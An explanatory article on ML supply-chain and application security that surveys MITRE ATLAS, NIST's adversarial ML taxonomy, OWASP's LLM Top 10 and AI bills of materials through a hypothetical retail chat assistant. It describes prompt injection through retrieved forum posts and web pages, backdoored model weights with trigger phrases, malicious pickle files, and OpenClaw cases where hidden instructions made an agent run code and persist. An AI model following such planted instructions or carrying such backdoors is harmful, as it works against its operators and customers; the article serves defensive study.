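# Threat catalogues and supply-chain documentation standards for machine learning systems

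## What can go wrong with a model, and the documents that describe it

A machine learning model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to turn an input into an output. Few organisations produce both from scratch. Most download a model that someone else trained, adjust it, run it with software that other people wrote, and connect it to their own documents and tools. A system's machine learning supply chain is everything it acquires or derives from others in this way: base models, adapters, datasets, code libraries, serving software and outside services.

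Any of these parts can already be unsafe when it arrives, and a system made of safe parts can still do harm once strangers give it input. Government agencies, standards bodies and volunteer groups have published documents to help people judge both problems. Some describe attacks, some rank risks, some define a format for listing a system's parts, and some set out what organisations should do.

### A support assistant, from download to use

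A retailer might want a chat assistant to answer customers' questions and settle small complaints. Its engineers start at a model hub, a public site where people publish models for others to download. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of models on Hugging Face, the largest hub, at over 1.8 million. The engineers choose an open-weight model, meaning one whose maker has released the weights for others to run and modify. The model is the assistant's first part from outside the company, and the retailer knows little about it beyond what the maker chose to write in its model card, a document on the model's purpose, training, performance and limits.

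Next the engineers fine-tune the model, which means they train it further on examples of their own. They leave the base model unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that shifts the model's answers, on several years of support tickets. The adapter is the retailer's own work, but customers wrote much of the text it was trained on.

An open-source serving library then loads the base model and the adapter into memory and answers requests. The library depends on other libraries, which have their own dependencies, and probably nobody at the retailer could name them all.

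The remaining two pieces are a document index and a refund tool. The index holds the returns policy, manufacturers' manuals and threads from a public user forum. When a customer asks a question, the system searches the index and pastes the best passages into the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search uses a second, smaller model, which is easy to forget and also comes from the hub. The refund tool is the retailer's own short program, which calls a payment company's service. If the model's output contains a refund instruction in the right format, the program issues the refund.

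Outside material therefore enters the system at five points before the first customer types anything: the download (two models), training (the tickets), serving (the library and its dependencies), the index (manuals and forum threads) and the payment service. After that, more enters with every message.

### Bad parts and misused parts

Supply-chain risk is the risk that a part was bad, or that someone altered it, before the retailer used it. An attacker might upload a model under a name one letter away from a famous one so that someone downloads it by mistake. Kellas and colleagues report that researchers have found malicious models on Hugging Face containing code that profiles the victim's machine, steals passwords and keys, or gives the attacker a remote command line.

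Application-level risk arises when every part is what its maker intended, but someone misuses the running system. A customer may type instructions that contradict the retailer's own. Or an attacker may post a forum thread claiming that support staff give a full refund on any order whose owner mentions the thread, and let the retailer's index pick it up. Both are examples of prompt injection, in which text that reaches a language model as input makes it act against the intentions of the application's operator or user. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces many such failures to the fact that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The same flaw underlies SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text from a web form is run as a database command. Checking every file and updating every library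 would not stop the forum thread from working.

NIST makes a similar but slightly different distinction, between attacks on training and attacks on the deployed model. A downloaded file that runs hostile code when opened is a supply-chain problem, but it interferes with neither the model's learning nor its answers. NIST considers such ordinary software attacks important to the security of AI systems but leaves them mostly outside its taxonomy, which focuses on attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning.

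Some failures involve both a defective component and an attack at run time. Suppose an attacker trained the base model to behave normally until a certain phrase appears in its input, and from then on to do whatever the message asks. Security researchers call this a backdoor and the phrase its trigger. A backdoor is one form of poisoning, which means tampering with training data or with a model so that the resulting model misbehaves. The retailer downloads the model, fine-tunes it and tests it, but finds nothing because no test contains the phrase. Months later, a customer types the phrase and asks for a refund on an order that never existed. The model was compromised before the retailer downloaded it, but the loss happens at run time, through an ordinary chat message, and only because the refund tool pays out based on the model's output alone.

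NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both the downstream user's fine-tuning and additional safety training, though this doesn't show how often they survive. NIST advises treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the application so that hostile output can do little damage. The retailer, for example, might cap refunds and check them against the order database. Such a check limits losses from both the forum thread and the backdoor. Better records of where the model came from would help only with the backdoor, and only if somebody already had reason to distrust the source.

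### Threat, weakness, vulnerability, control, risk

Security writers use *threat*, *weakness* and *vulnerability* in narrow senses that sometimes differ from one writer to another. NIST's online glossary has more than twenty definitions of *threat*, most of which describe a circumstance or event that could harm an organisation through its information systems. The *CWE Glossary* from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, is the better source for *weakness*. It defines a weakness as a condition in software, hardware or a service that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities, and a vulnerability as a flaw that results from a weakness and that an attacker can exploit to do damage. NIST's *vulnerability* entry mostly doesn't separate the two and treats a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat source could exploit, though one of its definitions is "The inability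 to withstand adversity." MITRE's distinction is worth keeping because two widely used numbering schemes depend on it.

Under NIST's *security control* entry, a control is a safeguard or countermeasure that protects a system and its information. Risk is the only one of the five terms that involves a quantity. Most definitions under NIST's *risk* entry make it a function of how bad an event would be and how likely it is.

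The retailer's assistant shows how these terms differ. The threat is that a criminal publishes a booby-trapped model. The weakness is a type of mistake, here software executing code from a file it has no reason to trust. If the retailer's version of the serving library contains that mistake in a form an attacker can exploit, the library has a vulnerability. A rule that engineers may load only file formats that contain no code would be a control. The risk depends on how likely the retailer is to download a booby-trapped model and on what an attacker could reach from the server.

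### Names and proofs

A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) identifier refers to a type of weakness, such as SQL injection (CWE-89), regardless of the product it occurs in. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier refers to one publicly known vulnerability in a specific product, as the Open Source Security Foundation's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* entry explains. An engineer can read CWE entries to learn what kinds of mistakes to look for, and check CVEs to decide whether to update the serving library immediately.

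That search works only if the engineer can name the software exactly. A package URL is a one-line identifier that gives the type of registry, the package's name and usually its version, in a fixed order. For instance, `pkg:pypi/torch@2.6.0` identifies version 2.6.0 of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, in the public registry of Python packages. The identifier only names the software, so it is not evidence that the copy on the retailer's server is genuine.

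A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from a file's contents. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash, and with a sound hash function nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same one. If a downloaded copy yields the hash that the publisher posted, it is the same file that the publisher hashed. NIST recommends this check for very large training datasets. Publishers sometimes distribute these as lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace the content they serve.

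A digital signature also shows where a file came from. The publisher signs the file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly these contents. Neither a hash nor a signature proves that the file is harmless, because an attacker can post a correct hash for a backdoored model and sign the file with his own valid key. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page recommends signed uploads but notes that a signature guarantees a file's origin, not its safety.

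### Model files that run code

Some model files can run malicious code on the computer that opens them. The main risk comes from pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects and long the default for PyTorch weights. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions that the loading program carries out to rebuild the saved object. One kind of instruction imports a function by name, and another calls it with values from the file. The format does not limit the choice of function, so a file can also run a command on the operating system. The documentation for Python's *pickle* module tells users never to load data that could have come from an untrusted source. Hugging Face demonstrates the danger with a file that prints a taunt but still returns the data the victim wanted, so an attack that printed nothing could go unnoticed.

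Hugging Face released an alternative, SafeTensors, in September 2022. A SafeTensors file contains only weight values, so it has nothing to execute. The default format matters because anyone can upload a model to the hub, according to *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, from EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group.

Pickle is still common, however. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in about 44.9% of the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. Many of these also offered a SafeTensors copy, so pickle was the only option in a smaller share. People who do load pickle are only partly protected. PyTorch's restricted loader, its default since version 2.6, permits only a short list of functions. In a sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered pickle alone, 15.4% contained a model that the loader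 would block, and maintainers of some libraries switch it off to keep their models working. Scanners instead search files for dangerous functions, but Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners.

The retailer can easily eliminate this danger by using the SafeTensors copy wherever one exists. The backdoor would remain, because it is in the weights.

### Four questions, four kinds of document

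An engineer who wants to know how attackers act needs a threat catalogue, which is a structured collection of attack methods with identifiers, descriptions and usually examples and defences. Many catalogues group these methods, called techniques, by tactic, which is the attacker's immediate aim, such as gaining first access. MITRE ATLAS is a prominent catalogue for AI systems. The retailer's engineers could use it to find ways to attack the assistant that they had not thought of.

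A catalogue is little help to a team with only a week to spend, because it does not rank the risks. Such a team can use a short, ranked risk list, such as the OWASP Top 10 from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation. The ranking reflects its authors' judgement about applications in general, so a retailer whose assistant can pay out money may have good reason to reorder it.

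A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of a system's components and their dependencies. An AI bill of materials extends the inventory to models, datasets and other AI-specific components. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, presents such an inventory as a map of the AI supply chain that shortens the response to newly found vulnerabilities. When a CVE for the serving library appears, the retailer can check the inventory to see whether it runs the affected version. The inventory also includes the forgotten search model.

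An inventory is much less useful against the forum thread, where every component on the list is sound. Dmitry Raidman, co-founder of Cybeats, a security company that builds tools for these inventories, sees a gap here. According to CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*, he praised the voluntary guidance on AI bills of materials that agencies from the G7 countries issued in May 2026 and thought it covered 80 to 90% of what is needed, but objected that it does not deal adequately with run time.

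Governments may ask an organisation to assess its risks, keep an inventory or demand one from its suppliers. They do this through guidance and sometimes through law. The G7 text is part of this guidance, although it covers the contents of an inventory.

All four kinds have roots in ordinary software security, where people catalogued attacks, ranked flaws and listed components well before they did so for AI. The AI versions are recent and still changing. NIST first published its taxonomy in January 2024 and finalised a revised edition, with a new index of attacks and mitigations, in March 2025. The G7 elements followed in May 2026. ANSSI credits the Italian and German cybersecurity agencies for the negotiations behind them, and expects the elements to be adapted as the technology changes.

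## Catalogues of attacks: MITRE ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks, which many security teams already use to name what an intruder did. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning covers many of the same attacks from a researcher's perspective. An ATLAS technique describes one step in an attacker's operation, while a NIST class describes a whole attack by what the attacker wants, controls and knows.

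### How ATLAS is built

ATLAS has five kinds of entry. A tactic is an attacker's goal, such as Initial Access, and a technique is a way of achieving it, such as compromising something the victim acquires from others. A sub-technique is a narrower version of a technique. A mitigation is a defence, such as keeping an AI bill of materials (AML.M0023), which MITRE links to the techniques it counters. A case study describes an attack, or a researcher's demonstration of one, as a series of steps, each tagged with a technique.

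Every ATLAS identifier starts with AML. The tactic Initial Access is AML.TA0004, the supply-chain technique is AML.T0010, and a sub-technique adds three digits, as in AML.T0010.003. Mitigations have an M in place of the T, and case studies have CS. People who cite ATLAS should give the number as well as the name, because names change. In September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the technique LLM Plugin Compromise became AI Agent Tool Invocation, but its number is still AML.T0053.

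MITRE distributes the catalogue in YAML, a plain-text format that both people and programs can read. MITRE's *ATLAS Data* describes the older layout, a single file with a version number and a list of matrices, each containing its tactics and techniques. The July 2026 release, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), has a newer layout that files each entry under its identifier. A technique's record contains its name, description, dates of creation and last change, maturity level, the kinds of system it applies to, and a reference to any matching ATT&CK entry.

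Acquire Public AI Artifacts (AML.T0002) is a typical record. It describes attackers who collect public models, datasets and software similar to the victim's so that they can practise an attack on their own systems. MITRE marks it as relevant to predictive, generative and agentic AI. An agentic system, or agent, lets a model call tools and take actions, as the retailer's assistant does with its refund tool. The retailer could filter the file on that field and drop records that apply only to predictive models, such as image classifiers.

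### Feasible, demonstrated, realized

The maturity field arrived with version 5.0.0 in September 2025. MITRE defines it as the level of evidence behind a technique's use, and there are three levels:

- Feasible: someone has shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: the technique has worked in a red team exercise (a test in which friendly specialists play the attacker) or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
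- Realized: a threat actor has used the technique in a real incident against an AI-enabled system.

These ratings do not measure difficulty or danger. In the July 2026 file, MITRE rates searching preprint servers for useful papers as Demonstrated but searching journals and conference proceedings as only Feasible. Criminals can clearly read journals too, so presumably MITRE has an example of the first technique but not yet of the second.

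A technique and its sub-techniques also have separate ratings. Acquire Public AI Artifacts is rated Realized, but its sub-technique for datasets is only Demonstrated. An engineer who sees Realized beside a broad technique should therefore check the rating of the sub-technique that fits their system before concluding that criminals have used it. This is especially important for the supply-chain technique, which covers both tampered computer chips and tampered models.

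### What ATLAS shares with ATT&CK

When the ATLAS website opened in June 2021, the catalogue had 16 tactics, 14 of which MITRE (2021) had imported from ATT&CK along with several techniques. The current file also has 16 tactics, 14 of which refer to an ATT&CK counterpart. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Model Access covers how an attacker gets access to the model, which might mean knowing its internals or only using a product that contains it. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a substitute model to practise on, poisoning the target model or crafting deceptive inputs.

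The tactics that ATLAS shares with ATT&CK can fall out of alignment when one catalogue changes. In April 2026, MITRE split the ATT&CK tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment in version 19 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Three months later, the ATLAS file still had a single tactic called Defense Evasion. A team that reports incidents in both catalogues has to decide for itself whether each ATLAS technique under that tactic belongs to Stealth or Defense Impairment.

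ATT&CK now has AI entries of its own. Two of the techniques new in version 19 concern attackers who use AI as a tool. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* describes adversaries who ask chatbots about a target's staff, technology and business relationships. *Generate Content* covers the fake personas, job adverts and voice recordings that support a fraud, whether or not AI made them, and has one sub-technique for written material and another for audio and video. The victim doesn't need to have any AI in either case. A third new entry is closer to the retailer's problem. According to *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, maintained by MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, attackers can hide text in Unicode characters that don't show on screen, and some might use this to put a prompt injection into an email that looks harmless to its human reader.

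Version 20 followed on 13 October 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that release lists "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" and a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure among the additions. Chris Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study aid for security exams, marks Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) and Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) as new, both under the Execution tactic.

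Until then, the rough rule of using ATT&CK for attacks that use AI and ATLAS for attacks on AI had worked quite well. It no longer holds for prompt injection. The retailer's hostile forum thread now fits an entry in each catalogue, and the entries are structured differently because ATLAS treats prompt injection as one technique with direct and indirect variants. ATLAS is still the catalogue to consult for tampered weights and training data.

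### From 30 techniques to 101

ATLAS opened with 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies. By September 2025, version 5.0.0 had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. The November release had 16 tactics, 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques, 32 mitigations and 42 case studies, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained* by the security vendor Vectra AI, which cites MITRE's changelog. MITRE (2026) released version 2026.05 with 16 tactics and, according to an outside index of the file, 101 techniques. That index must leave out sub-techniques, since the November release already had 140 techniques and sub-techniques together.

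The number of tactics has hardly changed, but some of the tactics on the list have. ATT&CK's full set of 14 included Privilege Escalation, Credential Access, Command and Control, and Lateral Movement. In the current ATLAS file, these four have creation dates between October 2023 and October 2025, so MITRE seems to have dropped them at some point after the launch and restored them one or two at a time. Lateral Movement, the last to be restored, now covers an intruder who moves from one part of a victim's AI environment to another, for instance into a model registry or a training pipeline.

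Many recent additions to ATLAS concern agents, including most of the 15 techniques and sub-techniques introduced in version 5.0.0. MITRE developed these with Zenity, a company that sells security for agents. In one of them, AI Agent Context Poisoning, an attacker plants instructions in an agent's long-term memory or in the current conversation. In another, Discover AI Agent Configuration, the attacker finds out what tools the agent has and what triggers them. In a third, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, the attacker smuggles data out through a tool that writes or sends something. Zenity says the stolen information travels in the tool's input fields, inside an action that looks legitimate.

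The first update of 2026 added five more techniques with Zenity's help. According to Zenity, they include stealing credentials through an agent's tools (AML.T0098), planting false or hostile data where a tool will fetch it (AML.T0099), and using an agent's tools to destroy files (AML.T0101). Zenity has a commercial interest in a catalogue that gives agents a lot of space. The techniques may still be real, but a contributor's business affects which ones get written up first.

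ATLAS has outside contributors besides Zenity. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank 16 organisations, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Siemens, for contributing to a project that began in 2024 and helped to produce more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over 10 mitigations and over 20 case studies. They also report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases. Version numbers now consist of a year and a month. Users should cite these rather than the date inside the file, because releases 2026.05 and 2026.07 both give 27 May 2026 as the day of the last change.

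### The supply-chain technique and its neighbours

AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) belongs to the tactic Initial Access. The attacker gets into the victim's system through something the victim acquires. A 2025 copy of the entry in the data of MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat information, divides the technique into hardware, software, data and model. MITRE has since added sub-techniques throughout the catalogue, so a current release may divide it more finely.

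For the retailer, hardware means the machines that run the model, which it probably rents. Software means the serving library and the dependencies that nobody could list in full. Model covers the base model and the small search model behind the document index. Data includes the public datasets that the base model's maker used for training, which the retailer never sees. It could also include the support tickets, since customers wrote much of their text.

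None of the four sub-techniques fits the remaining supplier, the payment company. A criminal who broke into the payment service and moved from there to the retailer would be using an ordinary method, which ATT&CK lists as Trusted Relationship (T1199). A retailer that checked its suppliers against ATLAS alone would miss one of the five points at which outside material enters its system.

Several nearby techniques concern the same parts of the assistant at other moments in an attack.

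| ATLAS technique | What the attacker does | Part of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Publish Poisoned Models (AML.T0058) | Uploads a tampered model for others to find | The model hub |
| Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018) | Changes a model's weights or structure | The base model before download, or the adapter on the retailer's server |
| Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) | Alters examples or labels used in training | The support tickets behind the adapter |
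| User Execution: Unsafe AI Artifacts (AML.T0011.000) | Gets someone to open a file that runs code | A model saved as a pickle |
| RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) | Plants text where a search will retrieve it | The document index |
| LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | Gets instructions to the model through retrieved material | The passages pasted into the model's input |
| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) | Plants content that an agent's tool will read | Order notes, if the refund tool ever reads them |
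| AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | Makes the model call a tool on his behalf | The refund tool |

One event often falls under several of these rows. An attacker who posts the forum thread promising a full refund is poisoning the index. MITRE's *Indirect*, the entry for indirect prompt injection, applies once the model takes in that text through a separate data channel, and tool invocation applies when the refund goes out. The retailer can interrupt the attack at each point with a different measure. It could leave public forums out of the index, strip instructions from retrieved passages (which is hard to do reliably), or limit refunds.

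Poison Training Data and Manipulate AI Model are easy to confuse because both can produce the same backdoor, but they require different access. An attacker can poison the tickets simply by being a customer who writes many complaints, but he needs access to the server where the retailer keeps the adapter to change it directly.

### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that carries out tasks on its user's own systems without constant human oversight. In late January and early February 2026, security researchers published a series of alarming findings about it, and on 9 February MITRE (2026) released an analysis of four of them. According to *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026), MITRE mapped each observed behaviour to a tactic and technique, drew the resulting paths as a graph, and looked for chokepoints, which are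 techniques that attackers repeatedly rely on.

The second of the four cases (AML.CS0049) is a supply-chain attack. OpenClaw's users can extend the agent with skills, small add-ons that anyone may share through a public registry. Researchers uploaded a skill containing a hidden instruction. When the agent used the skill, the instruction led it to run the researchers' code on the user's computer. The researchers also exploited flaws in the registry's programming interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

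In ATLAS, this attack begins with AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software, under Initial Access. It continues with LLM Prompt Injection, under Execution, because text that the model read and followed triggered the code. MITRE adds that an attacker could then steal credentials and other data, which would fall under the tactics Credential Access and Exfiltration. These last steps are hypothetical, since the researchers built only a proof of concept.

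In the fourth case (AML.CS0051), no one installs anything. Researchers at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, hid instructions on a web page, written to imitate the markers that OpenClaw uses to control its model. When the agent read the page, the model, without asking the user, called a tool for running commands. This ran a script that added lasting instructions to the agent's future system prompts, the text that the model receives before any user message. The researchers could then send new commands from a remote server. The attack chain runs from indirect prompt injection through tool invocation and persistence to command and control.

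The two attack chains start differently, one with a poisoned skill and the other with a web page, but both depend on the agent acting on text from an untrusted source. A bill of materials listing every installed skill might have helped against the first attack but not the second. MITRE found that prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to the agent's configuration were common across its investigations. Its mitigations for prompt injection include restricting tool use whenever untrusted data is involved. The retailer could do this by having the refund tool ignore any instruction that the model produced while forum text was in its input.

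Other techniques are less consistently matched with mitigations. The mitigation column reads "Still Under Investigation" for Modify AI Agent Configuration, which MITRE counted among the common techniques, and for malicious links and escapes from the agent's contained environment. To counter a compromised upstream model, MITRE recommends controlling access to stored models and data. This would stop an intruder from altering the retailer's copy, but it wouldn't help if the model was already backdoored when the retailer downloaded it. The table describes the latter case, in which an agent uses someone else's model without validating its fine-tuning data.

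The exercise produced a shared vocabulary, a small set of techniques to concentrate on, and advice of uneven quality. MITRE published the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report within a week of the last case, and Cunningham and Dotter describe it as a model for faster analysis of later events.

### How NIST sorts attacks

The 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2 classifies attacks first by whether the target system is predictive or generative, and then by four characteristics of the attack.

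The first is the attacker's goal, which may be to make the system unavailable or useless (an availability breakdown), to make it produce wrong or hostile output (an integrity violation), or to learn something private about the training data or the model (a privacy compromise). For generative systems, NIST adds misuse enablement, in which the attacker bypasses the owner's restrictions on the system's use. An example is a customer who talks the retailer's assistant into writing malware. Talking it into an undeserved refund would instead be an integrity violation.

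The taxonomy then classifies attacks by the attacker's access, which NIST calls capabilities. An attacker might control some of the training data, the model itself, or a resource such as a web page that the system will read when it runs. Often he can only send queries. The person who wrote the forum thread controls a resource and needs no account with the retailer.

Attackers have one of three levels of knowledge about a model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and learns by querying the model, and a grey-box attacker falls between the two. Open-weight models bring attackers closer to white-box knowledge, since anyone can download and study the weights that the retailer uses.

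Finally, attacks differ by the stage of the life cycle in which they occur. Poisoning occurs during training, while prompt injection and evasion occur during deployment. In evasion, someone alters an input slightly so that a classifier misclassifies it.

NIST divides poisoning into four classes. Availability poisoning degrades a model's overall performance. Targeted poisoning changes its behaviour on a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning changes it on any input that contains the trigger. Attackers typically carry out these three through the training data, but in model poisoning they alter the model directly. For generative AI, NIST groups data and model poisoning under supply-chain attacks.

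The attack classes have identifiers too, such as NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning. NIST also discusses mitigations for each group of attacks, without overstating how well they work. According to IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection*, NIST's position is that defences against direct prompt injection add some protection but cannot stop such attacks completely.

### One backdoor, classified twice

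The retailer's backdoored base model is a good test of both schemes because the attack begins in the supply chain, with the download, and ends in the running application, when the attacker types the trigger phrase and collects a refund.

A reasonable ATLAS classification has seven steps:

1. AI Attack Staging: the attacker poisons the model (Manipulate AI Model, AML.T0018).
2. Resource Development: he uploads it to the hub (Publish Poisoned Models, AML.T0058).
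3. Initial Access: the retailer downloads and deploys it (AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model, AML.T0010.003).
4. AI Model Access: he opens the chat window like any customer (AI-Enabled Product or Service, AML.T0047).
5. AI Attack Staging: he puts the trigger phrase into a message (Insert Backdoor Trigger, AML.T0043.004).
6. Execution: the model emits a refund instruction (AI Agent Tool Invocation, AML.T0053).
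7. Impact: the money leaves (External Harms: Financial Harm, AML.T0048.000).

The NIST taxonomy classifies the same attack as backdoor poisoning of a generative system through the supply chain, with the goal of an integrity violation. The attacker controls the model during training, when he plants the backdoor, and can query the model after deployment to use it. He has white-box knowledge of the base model because he made this version of it, but he may know nothing about the retailer's adapter or how the refund tool works.

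The ATLAS version omits that last detail. An attacker who doesn't know the format of a refund instruction may gain nothing from his backdoor until he has experimented with the live assistant, which would leave traces in the chat logs. ATLAS tags won't prompt an engineer to ask what the attacker would need to know. They also don't indicate how well backdoors survive later training, whereas NIST discusses the research on this.

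NIST's version has no place for the upload, the download or the payout. A reader would learn from it that the model had a backdoor, but not that the refund tool lost money by acting on a corrupted sentence. The reader also couldn't see where to intervene. In ATLAS this is fairly plain, since a check on the model's source belongs at the third step and a cap on refunds at the sixth. If the attacker had also hidden hostile code in the model file, ATLAS would have an entry for that too, while NIST mostly leaves out such ordinary software attacks.

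Neither classification is the only correct one. Another analyst might leave out the fourth step as too obvious to record, or classify the whole attack as model poisoning because the attacker had the weights. When an organisation compares counts of techniques from two teams, some of the difference may come from choices like these.

### Whether a catalogue can say how often

The usual complaint about catalogues like ATLAS is that they mix attacks that happen daily with attacks that happened once in a laboratory, and give no frequencies for either. A retailer with a limited budget needs to know which attacks are likely. Can it learn this from the maturity field and the case studies?

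A Realized rating in MITRE ATLAS shows that someone has used an attack outside a laboratory, which is useful in a budget meeting. But by MITRE's definition, a single incident is enough for the rating, so an attack that one criminal tried in 2023 and one that thousands of criminals try every morning would both be rated Realized.

The lower ratings are even harder to interpret, because they depend on somebody noticing the attack. A good backdoor has no visible effect until the attacker uses it, and even then the victim might see only a strange refund. Such an attack could be fairly common and still be rated Demonstrated for years. Prompt injection in a public chat window is far easier to spot and report. The maturity field therefore probably understates supply-chain attacks on weights relative to attacks on the running application, though nobody knows by how much.

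In the OpenClaw report, MITRE nonetheless proposes to "gauge attack maturity as a proxy for real-world likelihood". The definition of maturity doesn't fully support this use. Evidence that something has happened does bear on how likely it is, and if the retailer knew nothing else, it should deal with Realized techniques before Feasible ones. But maturity has only three values, so it can't show which of two Realized techniques is more likely, and many of the important techniques are Realized.

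The case studies add detail but suffer from selection bias. Vectra AI calls the 42 in the November 2025 release "real-world", but ATLAS uses the term "case study" broadly. All four OpenClaw cases came from security researchers, and at least two were demonstrations the researchers had built themselves. The only figure in them that resembles a measure of exposure comes from a researcher who found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the public internet in January 2026. Calculating a rate from that figure would require the total number of installations and the number of exposed ones that attackers had entered.

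An organisation that logs attackers' activity can count how often they use each technique. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used ATT&CK to classify the activity of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that 67.3% of the accounts used AI to prepare for attacks, such as by writing malware, and only 6.5% used it to move around inside a compromised network.

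These are real proportions, which ATLAS cannot offer, but they cover only people who attack with AI, not attacks on systems like the retailer's. They also come from one company's customers, and Anthropic picked the 832 accounts from a larger number of banned ones because it had enough detail on them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's own report on the analysis, also questions judging attackers by how many techniques they use, a habit that catalogues encourage. According to IT-Online, the least skilled users in the sample used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, a small difference that Anthropic attributes to AI doing the difficult work for both.

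The complaint is therefore largely right about ranking. But a catalogue is best suited to making sure that a team has at least considered an attack, and the complaint has less force against that use. The retailer's engineers can see that their index would accept a poisoned forum thread without knowing how many such threads exist.

The retailer could also log messages in which users try to provoke a refund from the running assistant. After a few months, it would know more about how often these attacks occur than it could learn from any public catalogue. This won't work for supply-chain attacks, because a company that downloads two models a year will learn almost nothing from its own experience. Model hubs are better placed to measure these attacks because they see every upload. If a hub published how many malicious models it removed each month, by ATLAS technique and as a share of all uploads,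 the figures would give a first indication of how common such models are, though they would cover only the ones the hub caught.

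## Ranked risk lists for applications: the OWASP Top Tens

Unlike ATLAS, the OWASP Top Tens rank risks, and each is short enough to read in an afternoon. The original list covers web applications. OWASP published its first list for large language models (LLMs) in 2023 and its third, the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026, in August 2026. The 2026 edition is the first in which records of real incidents affected the ranking.

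The OWASP GenAI Security Project's download page, *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), gives the publication date as 3 August. Eric (2026) compared OWASP's pages in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* and found that some coverage gives 4 August, the date on the first cover. He adds that on 12 August OWASP's main page for the list still showed the 2025 edition and stated that there was nothing newer. Anyone citing an entry should therefore check which edition it comes from.

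### The 2026 list, in order

| 2026 entry | 2025 place | What it could mean for the retailer's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | 1 | A forum thread in the index talks the model into a refund. |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | The adapter, trained on support tickets, repeats one customer's address to another. |
| LLM03 Excessive Agency | 6 | The refund tool pays any sum on the strength of the model's output alone. |
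| LLM04 Supply Chain | 3 | The downloaded base model is not the one its name and model card describe. |
| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | A customer files hundreds of complaints written to teach the adapter that a certain phrase earns a refund. |
| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | 10 | A bot asks thousands of long questions, and the retailer pays for the computing. |
| LLM07 Misinformation | 9 | The model invents a 90-day return period, and the refund tool acts on it. |
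| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | 7, as System Prompt Leakage | A customer coaxes the model into revealing the format of a refund instruction. |
| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | The document search hands a customer a passage that only staff should see. |
| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | 5 | The chat page treats the model's answer as web code and runs a script hidden in it. |

Only the first two entries kept their 2025 places. Unbounded Consumption climbed four places, Excessive Agency three and Misinformation two. Improper Output Handling fell five, and each of the others fell one.

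A lower rank does not necessarily mean a smaller risk. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that Improper Output Handling fell because everything above it had become more urgent. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry was expanded and now includes chat windows that automatically fetch any link in the model's output, which an attacker can use to send data out of the system.

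The rise of Excessive Agency reflects a change in what companies build. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, but that by 2026 agents with memory, tools and permissions had become normal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives OWASP's three causes of Excessive Agency: too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. The retailer's refund tool could have all three. It might be able to change delivery addresses as well as issue refunds, its account with the payment company might cover every order instead of only the current customer's, and it might issue large refunds without human approval.

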